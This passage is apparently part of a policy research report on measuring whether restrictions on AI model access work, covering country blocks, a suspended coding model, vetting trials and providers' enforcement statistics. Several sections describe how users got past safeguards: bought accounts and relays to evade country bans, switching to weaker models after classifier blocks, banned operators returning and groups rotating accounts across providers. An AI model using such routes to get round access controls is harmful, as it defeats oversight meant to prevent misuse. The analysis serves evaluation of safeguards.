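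The Italian authority's order and OpenAI's block began at almost the same time, so the Italian studies measure the combined effect of prohibition and enforcement. They also can't isolate the effect of having access without better data on who still had it.

### Countries that OpenAI excluded

OpenAI has excluded China, Russia and Iran from ChatGPT since its launch. At first, opening an account required an IP address and a phone number in a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these restrictions kept scientists in the excluded countries from using ChatGPT.

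There is no public record of who uses ChatGPT, so Bao and colleagues looked for traces of it in the abstracts of preprints, which are scientific papers posted online before publication. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed and asked ChatGPT to polish them. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to tell the originals from the polished versions. It was right about 97% of the time on abstracts in biology and medicine, and 94% of the time on a second collection, mostly in computing, physics and mathematics. Its errors were not significantly more common for the excluded countries, which matters because some detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language as AI-generated.

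By August 2023, the classifier attributed about 12.6% of preprints to ChatGPT. Some of these were false positives, since it also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts posted before ChatGPT came out. The estimate was about 22% for China and 11% for countries where ChatGPT was allowed.

The paper's abstract describes use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which must mean percentage points, although the abstract doesn't specify this. A relative increase of 7.7% on a base of 11% would be less than one point, while the gap in the main regression for biology and medicine is 7.9 points. A variant of that regression, which assigns each preprint to the country of its last author, gives exactly 7.7. The gap in the second collection is much smaller, at 2.2 points, so 7.7 is not a good summary of science as a whole.

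The gap also took time to appear. In the table, a positive number means that the classifier flagged more preprints from excluded countries.

| Field | Gap before ChatGPT | Gap in ChatGPT's first ten weeks | Gap from launch to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | +0.3 points | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and others | −1.7 points | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |

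During the first ten weeks, ChatGPT had no major public competitor, so the classifier was almost certainly not detecting some other chatbot. Neither gap in that period is statistically significant. Most of the gap in the second row already existed before anybody could have used ChatGPT, so it is only weak evidence that the exclusion reduced use at first. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves only −0.4 points for the first ten weeks and +3.9 for the whole period. This correction is rough because the regressions also adjust for subject and month, but it suggests that scientists in excluded countries used ChatGPT about as much as others at first and more later.

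High use in China shows that many scientists there got around the exclusion. The exclusion may still have reduced use, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere did. Most of them publish in a foreign language, and the classifier detects help with English. If scientists would have used ChatGPT for 30% of Chinese preprints under open access, the observed 22% would mean that the exclusion prevented about a quarter of use.

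Bao and colleagues tested this objection by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the excluded countries. This makes a large hidden effect less likely, but scientists in China and South Korea can differ in many other ways, including the pressure to publish in English. Most of the study's preprints from excluded countries came from China, so the test is close to a comparison of China with a few other countries.

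The study's regressions compare preprints from countries with and without legal access in the same month. A better test would follow the same country as its access changed. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Ukraine in February 2023, Saudi Arabia that August, and Egypt and Vietnam that November. If exclusion had been reducing use, use in each of these countries should have jumped when it ended, compared with countries whose access stayed the same. But nearly all the preprints from excluded countries came from China, Russia and Iran, so there may be too few from the countries that gained access to detect a jump.

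Getting round the exclusion was fairly easy. People in restricted countries could buy approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses, or pay someone to pass their requests on to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced stronger blocking from July 2024 without changing which countries it excluded. Comparing use before and after that date would have given good evidence on the effect of enforcement, but the data end in March 2024. The study is therefore about the combined effect of a company's prohibition and its enforcement on who has access. It can't separate the two or show what harm or benefit the access led to.

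### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received an order from the American government aimed at foreign nationals, but it shut the model down for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after changes to the model's safeguards.

Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals, so American users could not serve as a comparison group. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) instead compared developers who had used Fable 5 with developers who had not. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a programmer's work that names the model involved. Hua used these lines to find 297 GitHub users who had worked with Fable 5 in the three days before the order, and 8,908 who had worked with Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, but never with Fable 5.

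The main outcome was whether a "pull request", a proposal to add some code to a project, was merged into the project within seven days. Hua's regression is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Y is 1 if a request that developer *i* opened on day *t* was merged in time, and 0 otherwise. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, γₜ for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and εᵢₜ for chance. P0, P1 and P3 mark the periods in the table below and apply only to the Fable 5 users. The suspension has no term because it is the baseline for the other periods.

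| Period in 2026 | Claude requests that named Fable 5 | All requests merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| P0: before release, 26 May–9 June | | 92.7% |
| P1: available, 9–12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspended, 15–30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| P3: restored, 2–15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% |

Both columns of percentages are for the 297 Fable 5 users. The first covers only requests with a line that credits Claude.

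The estimated effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃, which compares the two periods with Fable 5 to the suspension. Access raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). This is an intention-to-treat estimate, because developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything even when they could. On average, its share of their requests was about 54 points higher with access than without. Dividing by 0.54 gives an effect of roughly 2.7 points per request that used Fable 5 (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

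The coefficient β₀ is a placebo test. Nobody had Fable 5 before the release or during the suspension, so the two groups should have differed by the same amount in both periods. The estimate is −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. It is not statistically significant, but it is larger than the effect under study, and the test cannot rule out that the groups drifted apart by several points for reasons unrelated to Fable 5.

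A bigger difficulty is that the merge rate had almost no room to rise, because only about 8% of the Fable 5 users' requests went unmerged during the suspension. Halving this share would raise the merge rate by about four points, which is still inside the interval. The study therefore can't rule out that Fable 5 prevented half of all failures.

A merge is also a weak test of the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical request took less than half an hour from opening to merging. Hua acknowledges that a merge shows only that the developer considered the work finished. The merge rate would probably stay the same even if Fable 5 wrote code that was safer or easier to maintain, or saved an afternoon of work.

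Among the other measures Hua tried, the share of requests merged within an hour started at about three-quarters, so it had more room to rise. It didn't change, though its interval extends almost six points either way. Hua also looked at five occasions in 2026 when developers chose to switch to a newer Claude model. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points on average, with a much narrower interval from −1.9 to +0.2. This makes a large hidden benefit of Fable 5 less likely, but these developers were also already merging about 95% of their requests, so their merge rate had little room to rise.

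The order may also have changed which work the study captured. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who were active during the suspension, only 84 opened a request that credited Claude. The others may have stopped adding the credit line, worked without AI, or switched to another company's model. When Hua included all the requests from these developers, the estimated effect was 0.5 points. But Fable 5 had contributed to only a small part of that work, so a real effect would be hard to detect.

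Of the three cases, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of possession. Users faced no penalty, and almost nobody seems to have kept using Fable 5, so enforcement and evasion hardly complicate the comparison. The comparison measures the value of having Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8 for routine programming, among people keen enough to try a new model within three days. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test, but during the suspension 75% of the Fable 5 users' Claude requests named Opus 4.8, and these users opened about as many requests per day as before.

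### Why lawful use is a poor guide to misuse

The studies of all three restrictions mostly measure things people do openly. A criminal doesn't post an attack program on GitHub for others to review or describe it in a preprint. Even if some people in these studies were also criminals, the data would show only their lawful work.

Withdrawing Fable 5 could have prevented some harm even though programmers managed well without it. Hua attributes the small effect to developers mostly giving AI tasks that the older model could already do. But an attacker may need help with a task just beyond the older model. In AISI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Such an improvement could help an attacker greatly without changing how often programmers merge their code.

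The public version of Fable 5 also had safeguards. On one test of difficult computer tasks, about a fifth of its runs fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Losing Fable 5 may have made no difference for some sensitive requests, because Opus 4.8 was already answering them.

An average over many users is also the wrong measure when a few people cause most of the harm. If one developer in 1,000 were a serious attacker, a group of 297 would probably contain none. Bonabi and colleagues' much larger sample might contain 88, but their activity would not noticeably change the average even if all of it were public.

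The evidence on evasion is more relevant to misuse. Scientists in China and internet users in Italy got around location-based blocks, and would-be criminals have at least as much reason to try and could buy the same accounts and phone numbers. But their rates of evasion may differ. Bao and colleagues point out that scientists may be unusually skilled or motivated. Criminals also have to worry that a purchased account will leave a trail, and providers have more reason to look for people planning attacks than for scientists editing abstracts.

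### Letting chance decide who gets access

Vetted programmes can produce better evidence because the provider controls who gets access and when. The simplest design is a lottery. Suppose 400 security teams qualify for a restricted hacking model, but the provider can support only 200. It draws 200 names and then compares all the winners with all the losers, for example by the number of serious flaws each team repairs in three months. The provider can admit the most urgent applicants, such as hospitals under attack, without a lottery as long as it leaves them out of the analysis. The result then applies to ordinary applicants, who are usually the ones affected when a programme expands.

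Many winners may not use the model. Hua cites a field experiment at one company in which only 44% of developers who were offered an AI coding tool adopted it within 29 weeks. If 44% of winning teams used the model and winning the lottery led to an average of 2.2 extra repairs per team, then using the model led to an average of 5 extra repairs (2.2 / 0.44). This assumes that the offer alone made no difference. Low uptake also makes the trial much less precise. The number of teams required is inversely proportional to the square of the share of winners who use the model, so at 44% the trial would need about five times as many teams (1 / 0.44² ≈ 5.2) as it would if every winner used it.

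If the provider intends to admit everyone eventually, it can randomise the order of admission instead. The comparison below assumes four groups of 100 teams, with a new group admitted each month.

| Month | Teams with access | Teams still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 |

This is easier to defend to applicants, because nobody is refused for good. But it can measure the effect of only up to three months' access, because no comparison group is left in the fourth month. Teams that know their turn is coming might also put off difficult repairs until they have the model. Waiting teams would then do worse than they would have without the programme, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of access. The provider also has to keep to the schedule, which was not fully achieved in the Californian trial of gun recovery teams.

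Because some repairs also protect the waiting teams, the trial could randomise programs instead of teams. For example, the provider could take 200 widely used open-source programs, have approved teams search a random half of them first, and count how often criminals exploit each program over the following months. Each repair would then count towards the group containing the repaired program, no matter who benefits. This design also measures harm more directly than counting repairs. Its main risk is displacement, because attackers who find the first 100 programs harder to break into may turn to the other 100, which would exaggerate the benefit.

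### Comparing applicants on either side of a threshold

A provider that refuses to use a lottery can still learn about the effect of access from its admission rule if it scores applicants. Suppose it gives each application up to 100 points for identity checks, experience and security, and admits everyone with at least 70. Admitted teams then repair an average of 30 flaws each, and rejected teams repair 14. The difference of 16 overstates the effect of access, because better-organised teams get higher scores and would have repaired more flaws even without access.

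Teams that score 69 and 71 should be nearly alike, though, apart from the fact that only one of them gets the model. This is the idea behind a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in the outcome at the threshold. A simple version is

Yᵢ = α + τDᵢ + β(Sᵢ − 70) + εᵢ.

Here Y is the number of flaws that team *i* repairs, S is its score, and D is 1 if the score is at least 70 and 0 otherwise. β is the number of extra repairs associated with each extra point, and τ is the jump in repairs at the threshold. Suppose that admitted teams score 86 on average, rejected teams score 46, and each point is associated with 0.25 more repairs. The 40-point gap then accounts for 10 of the 16 extra repairs, which leaves 6 as the effect of access.

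The method fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A reviewer who likes an application might raise its score from 69 to 70, or applicants might learn the rule and hire a consultant to help them gain the last few points. Investigators can check for this by looking for unusually many scores just above 70 and very few just below. They also need enough applicants near the threshold, but a programme with 400 might have only 30 within two points of it.

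The estimate applies to borderline applicants, and the effect could be quite different for the strongest ones. This makes the estimate more useful to a provider considering lowering its threshold from 70 to 65, since borderline applicants are the most similar to those it would newly admit. The comparison isn't possible if all the admission requirements are yes-or-no, such as holding a certificate. It might be possible with a first-come, first-served cut-off, if the last team admitted and the first team turned away applied within hours of each other.

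All of these designs measure the benefit to defenders better than the risk of misuse. If one approved team in 1,000 misused the model each year, a lottery with 200 winners would have an average of 0.2 cases a year, and most such lotteries would have none. A trial would have to be enormous to detect a doubling of that rate. Randomly admitting people who failed the checks would measure the risk faster, but no responsible provider would do it. Opening a restricted model to different countries in random order would involve far more users, but the Chinese preprints suggest that many people would use the model before their country had access.

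## Measuring how well providers enforce their own restrictions

A lottery among applicants shows what approved users do with a restricted model, but not how well the provider keeps out rejected applicants or how soon it notices an approved user who turns to crime. Most evidence on enforcement comes from the providers themselves, and their figures are easy to misread.

### The steps between misuse and a closed account

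Enforcement on a hosted model often begins with an identity check. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) puts the cost of commercial identity checks at under $2 per user and expects them mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. Once a customer is using the model, a classifier (usually a smaller AI system) screens requests and answers. It can block a request, or let it through and flag the account. Staff review the flagged accounts, close some and report some to the authorities. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that providers have lawful ways to share threat information with the authorities but no clear duty to do so.

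Some misuse escapes at each step. Suppose that screening flags 80% of malicious accounts, that reviewers recognise 90% of those, and that they close 70% of the recognised accounts before the user has got what he wanted. The provider then stops

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

of malicious accounts in time. If half of the people behind them return under new names, it keeps out only 25%. A company could truthfully publish 80%, 50% or 25% as its success rate.

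Closing an account late may achieve little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a customer who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the system was already running on local computers with other models, so the ban stopped only his further design work.

### Why counts of closed accounts mislead

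The number of malicious accounts a provider closes equals the number that exist multiplied by the share it detects. In an invented example, closures rise from 100 to 150.

| | First year | Second year, better detection | Second year, same detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Share detected | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Malicious accounts | 1,000 | 750 | 1,500 |

The same rise in account closures could mean that misuse fell by a quarter or rose by half. We need the detection rate to tell which, and that rate depends on how many malicious accounts went undetected.

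Detection also affects which kinds of misuse appear common. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. If only half of all malicious accounts made such tools, but Anthropic caught 20% of those and 10% of the rest, tool-makers would still be 67% of the accounts it banned.

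An account doesn't necessarily correspond to one person, either. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were copying Claude's abilities by distillation. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic moved to a second pool. That operation alone could add more to a yearly total than the 832 hacking accounts. In another case, one account passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that researchers have seen extremists share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

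Companies close accounts for several reasons. Anthropic banned two toxin researchers for using Claude from regions where it doesn't offer the service, which is easier to establish than whether their work was dangerous. A total that combines such bans with bans for attempted attacks doesn't show how many of each there were.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 users are malicious, and its screening catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The screening then flags 99 malicious users and about 1,000 others, so only 9% of the flagged users are malicious.

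In general, if a share *p* of users is malicious, screening catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the malicious share of flagged users is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching the last malicious user would hardly change this figure. Halving the false alarms would raise it from 9% to about 17%.

It also matters whether an error rate applies to users or to requests. If screening wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and each user makes 100 a month, about 9.5% of innocent users will get at least one false alarm that month, or roughly 95,000 in every million. Wybitul cites a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5% of queries for one of Anthropic's classifier systems, which by the same calculation would affect 39% of users. The calculation assumes that errors fall on users at random. In practice they probably fall mostly on biologists and security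 engineers, so fewer people would be affected, but much more often.

Human review removes many false alarms. If reviewers close 90% of the flagged accounts that are malicious and 2% of those that are innocent, they close about 89 malicious accounts and 20 innocent ones, so nearly a fifth of the closures are still mistakes.

These calculations assume that someone can eventually establish which users were malicious. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the biological research it had stopped was legitimate, and chose to err on the side of caution. The count needs a third category for unresolved cases, because labeling them all "misuse" makes the screening look more accurate than anyone knows it to be.

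### Anthropic's disclosure about biology

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check the cases. Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is.

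Results can depend heavily on the measure. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic found evidence that the classifier had blocked every related exchange, which is a perfect score by that measure. But the request came from a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, yet the operator returned within days. The platform also began sending biology requests to other companies' models.

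In the second case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers had blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. If that is right, enforcement reduced the uplift without reducing use, and a count of messages would not show the benefit. But the estimate is Anthropic's own judgement, and nobody compared the researcher's progress with that of someone working without a model.

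The classifier let most of the toxin researchers' work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new compounds. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition of misuse, so a provider needs to write down its definition before it calculates a detection rate.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is more systematic than a set of chosen cases, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many efforts it missed.

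Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. Some people may also have misused these models and hidden it better.

### Who tested Fable 5's safeguards, and against what

After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, an American export order led Anthropic to take the model offline. When the order was lifted, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's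 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but gives no test results.

Other published figures measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, says that skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. In its September report, Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but did less well when the purpose was harder to see.

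| Result | Who reported it | Tested against |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99% blocked | Anthropic | One technique it already knew about |
| "Extraordinarily strong" | CAISI, according to Anthropic | Not stated |
| Bypassed about half the time | *International AI Safety Report* | Skilled attackers with ten attempts |
| Nine in ten refused | Anthropic | One operator's openly malicious requests |

Persistent attackers can often succeed even when safeguards block most single attempts. If safeguards blocked 93.3% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With a 99% block rate, he would need 69 attempts for the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and providers can close the account.

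The 99% figure also doesn't measure how much harm the new classifier prevents. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these findings are right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 removed almost no uplift. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, which implies that the suspended model had posed little extra danger, but other researchers could repeat the test.

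A block rate should come with a false-alarm rate, because a filter that refused everything would block 100% of harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, but doesn't say how many more.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies also want shared procedures for responding to bypasses. If independent testers did the scoring, results from different companies would be much easier to compare.

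Comparisons are hard for now, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use and wide differences in what developers disclose. GovAI's August 2026 review classes monitoring and access control as deployment measures, and pre-release testing as governance that informs them. The Fable 5 results come mostly from pre-release testing. Good results there are a reason to expect that monitoring will work, but confirming this requires evidence from actual use.

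### When banned users go to another provider

A ban can remove all of a person's misuse from one company's records without preventing much harm. Suppose company A bans 100 people who each have a 5% chance of carrying out a successful attack with its model. With company B's model the chance is 4%, and with neither it is 2%. If 70 of them move to company B and 30 give up on AI, the expected number of attacks falls from 5 to

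70 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.02 = 3.4.

Attacks through company A's service fall from 5 to zero, but the total falls by only about a third. If company B had weaker safeguards and its model gave people a 6% chance, the total would fall only to 4.8. Misuse at company B would also rise, even though its enforcement was no worse than before.

Some people already use several companies' models. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, in 57 sessions, and they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions had special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters passed their questions up to these units. When a company blocked an account, trained members moved to another.

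A group organised like this can lose access to one provider and carry on the same day. The study can't show how often that happened or how much it mattered. It relies on the memories of a few former members, and it doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. It also didn't test the newest safeguards. It is still fairly strong evidence that bans on single accounts can fail against an organised group, because the interviewees knew the practice first-hand and providers' records could easily miss it.

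In *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026), OpenAI said that it disables such accounts, blocks related ones and works with law enforcement. Anthropic said that no single company could counter these threats.

Banned users can also switch to open-weight models on their own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could disclose the biology cases partly because it runs its own models. A provider that drives people to unmonitored copies may therefore reduce evidence of misuse more than it reduces misuse.

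Criminals' online discussions provide evidence across all providers. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde examined more than 100 million posts on underground forums. They found that many criminals struggled to benefit from AI and that the major chatbots' safeguards limited some harmful uses. Anthropic, by contrast, said in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Both could be true, since people who fail have more reason to ask for help on a forum, while Anthropic selected its most notable cases. Neither source shows what share of would-be attackers succeed.

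### Authorised test accounts

A provider can estimate its detection rate by having an outside team imitate known kinds of misuse, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The team might open 60 accounts without telling the provider's reviewers which ones they were. If the reviewers closed 45 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. The team could also record how long each closure took, and use a second set of accounts for innocent work in the same fields to measure how often reviewers close accounts wrongly.

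The result would apply only to the behaviour the team imitated. It would overstate how well the provider enforces its restrictions if every script came from a case the provider had already caught, so some scripts should come from police files or other companies.

This design raises the fewest privacy concerns because nobody has to read a customer's conversations. But the testers risk being reported to the police as suspects. To prevent this, an independent body could hold a sealed list of the test accounts and check it before any report goes to the police.

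### Stricter screening in random order

A provider that plans to tighten its screening could start with a random half of its accounts. The rule would be the same for both halves, so a difference between them would be due to the stricter enforcement.

Closures are a poor outcome for such a trial because stricter screening changes how much misuse the provider notices. A separate team should check both halves afterwards in the same way, without knowing which is which. The results might look like this:

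| | Old screening | Stricter screening |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 40 | 70 |
| Harmful answers found in the later check | 60 | 30 |

The closures seem to show more misuse under stricter screening, but the later check shows that only half as many harmful answers got through. Someone with accounts in both halves of the trial could move their activity to the laxer half and exaggerate the difference, so the provider should keep accounts that appear linked in the same half. The trial still wouldn't count people who left for another company.

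Wybitul suggests partial rollouts to measure what new controls cost legitimate users, and the same trial could do that too.

The later check is open to a privacy objection because the provider must keep and search ordinary people's conversations. Software could do most of the searching, staff could read only what it flags, and the provider could delete the text on a fixed date and publish only totals. People in the stricter half would still face extra scrutiny they hadn't chosen, so the trial should be short and include a quick way to appeal.

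### Reviewing use that nobody flagged

Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of accounts that screening had passed, but misuse is rare and a sample could easily miss it. If reviewers check *n* accounts and find no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they checked 10,000 accounts and found none, there could still be up to about 300 malicious users in a million, three times as many as in the earlier example.

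Reviewers can work more efficiently by sampling the most suspicious unflagged accounts at a higher rate. Suppose 10,000 accounts scored just below the threshold for a flag. Reviewers check a random 2,000 of them and find eight malicious ones, which implies about 40 in the whole group. If screening had caught 60 malicious accounts, its detection rate is at most about 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%, leaving aside sampling error. The rate could be much lower, because there may be more malicious accounts among those with lower scores.

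This design intrudes most on privacy, since nearly everyone whose conversations the reviewers read will be innocent. Reviewers could work on the company's premises, see text without names and take away only counts. A September 2026 paper from GovAI argues that assessors embedded in a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems. Such assessors could do this work. But removing names also removes evidence. In the chikungunya case, part of the concern was that a military institute would do the research. Reviewers could first read the anonymous text and ask for the user's affiliation only when it would change their decision. Reviewers also can't sample conversations from customers whose data the provider has agreed not to keep, so the rate should be published with the share of use it covers.

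### Matching banned users across providers

To measure displacement, companies have to compare their records. Suppose company A bans 200 people, and 60 of them open accounts with company B within a month. Of 200 similar customers whom company A didn't ban, 8 do the same. About 52 people, or 26% of those banned, therefore appear to have moved to company B because of the bans. The true figure could be higher, because the records won't match people who sign up under false names or include those who move to open-weight models.

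LawAI argues for central reporting so that one developer can warn the others about users who move between models. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and between 70% and 91% of them, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that sharing information about incidents and security threats would reduce that risk. 98% thought such sharing was technically feasible. These are opinions rather than measured effects, but Anthropic already passes some findings to other developers, so it must be possible to overcome the practical obstacles.

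Sharing customer lists would expose many people who had done nothing wrong. Replacing phone numbers with codes isn't enough, because someone could generate the code for every possible number and look for matches. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, can let two companies learn how many entries their lists have in common without showing each other the lists, and a study of displacement needs only that number. Using the matches to ban people would be more dangerous, because one company's mistaken ban could then cut a person off from all of them.

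## Weighing harm prevented against legitimate use lost

A restriction can keep out most malicious users, with few of them switching to another company's AI, and still do more harm than good if it also stops legitimate work. To judge a restriction, we have to estimate the harm it prevents and the legitimate work it stops, then compare them.

### From separate effects to a verdict

The effects of prohibition and enforcement together show how much harm a restriction prevents. From that, one subtracts the value of the legitimate use it stops and the cost of running it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the balance between the first two the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

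- Value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses affected / share of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

The paper's verbal definition of the targetedness ratio inverts the fraction, but the equation is clear. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented divided by the value of the use lost, so a restriction can be worthwhile only if it is above 1.

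For example, suppose a hacking model has 100 malicious users, who each cause $1 million of damage a year with it, and a million legitimate users, who each gain $500. The value ratio is 0.2, because the model does five times as much good as harm. Anyone who loses access to the model switches to other tools. With those tools, a malicious user does half as much damage, and a legitimate user loses $400 of the $500 gain.

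| | Vetting users | Withdrawing the model from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses affected | 80% | 100% |
| Legitimate uses affected | 2% | 100% |
| Targetedness ratio | 25 | 0.625 |
| Harm prevented | $40 million | $50 million |
| Legitimate use lost | $8 million | $400 million |
| Product of the two ratios | 5 | 0.125 |

Vetting is worthwhile here if it costs less than $32 million a year to run, even though the model does far more good than harm. Withdrawing the model would prevent slightly more harm than vetting, but the legitimate use lost would be worth eight times the harm prevented.

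Officials rarely have such numbers, so Anderljung and Hazell also describe three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability:

- Measures that limit the damage or punish the offender afterwards don't work well enough.
- The harm from misuse is large, either compared with the benefits of use or in absolute terms.
- The restriction can be targeted so that it has little effect on legitimate use.

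They consider capability restrictions blunt because a provider has to act before anyone has done harm and often can't tell what a request is for. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a later version of the paper, keeps the three conditions and adds DNA order screening as an example of restricting something other than AI.

### Vulnerability discovery and virology

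Both papers apply the framework to toxins, harmful images and targeted phishing emails. The framework leads to different conclusions about the two capabilities that companies now restrict most.

For vulnerability discovery, measures other than restriction work fairly well, but slowly. Software makers can repair flaws and design programs so that a flaw in one part doesn't expose the rest. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a defender could eventually become invulnerable, if flawless code is possible. The harm ranges from a nuisance to the failure of a power grid. It is difficult to restrict only attackers because defenders make the same requests, though vetting helps. These conditions favour a temporary restriction with early access for defenders much more than a permanent restriction. The delay would serve as what Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

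The case for restricting help with virology is stronger because the harm could be enormous and would be very hard to limit afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects defence against an engineered pandemic virus to take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Restrictions also look easier to target, since few people need help making a virus spread more easily, and a filter on that topic would leave most of biology unaffected. But those few include people who work on vaccines, so the loss of legitimate use could be serious. Anderljung and Hazell propose an approval process for researchers who develop countermeasures to toxins, and virologists could have one too.

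The main doubt about restricting access to virology capabilities is how much the models help an attacker, because the trial with laboratory novices found no clear improvement. This uplift affects the ratio through the average effect on misuses, although it is not one of the three conditions. A restriction also has to be compared with less burdensome alternatives. If screening DNA orders would stop the same attackers, restricting the model as well would prevent little further harm.

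### What approved defenders gained

The best-known benefit of vetted access is that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after searching the browser's code with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reports that earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. Mozilla found no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos couldn't, but it also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was therefore speed and cost, and a well-funded attacker could have found the same flaws without it.

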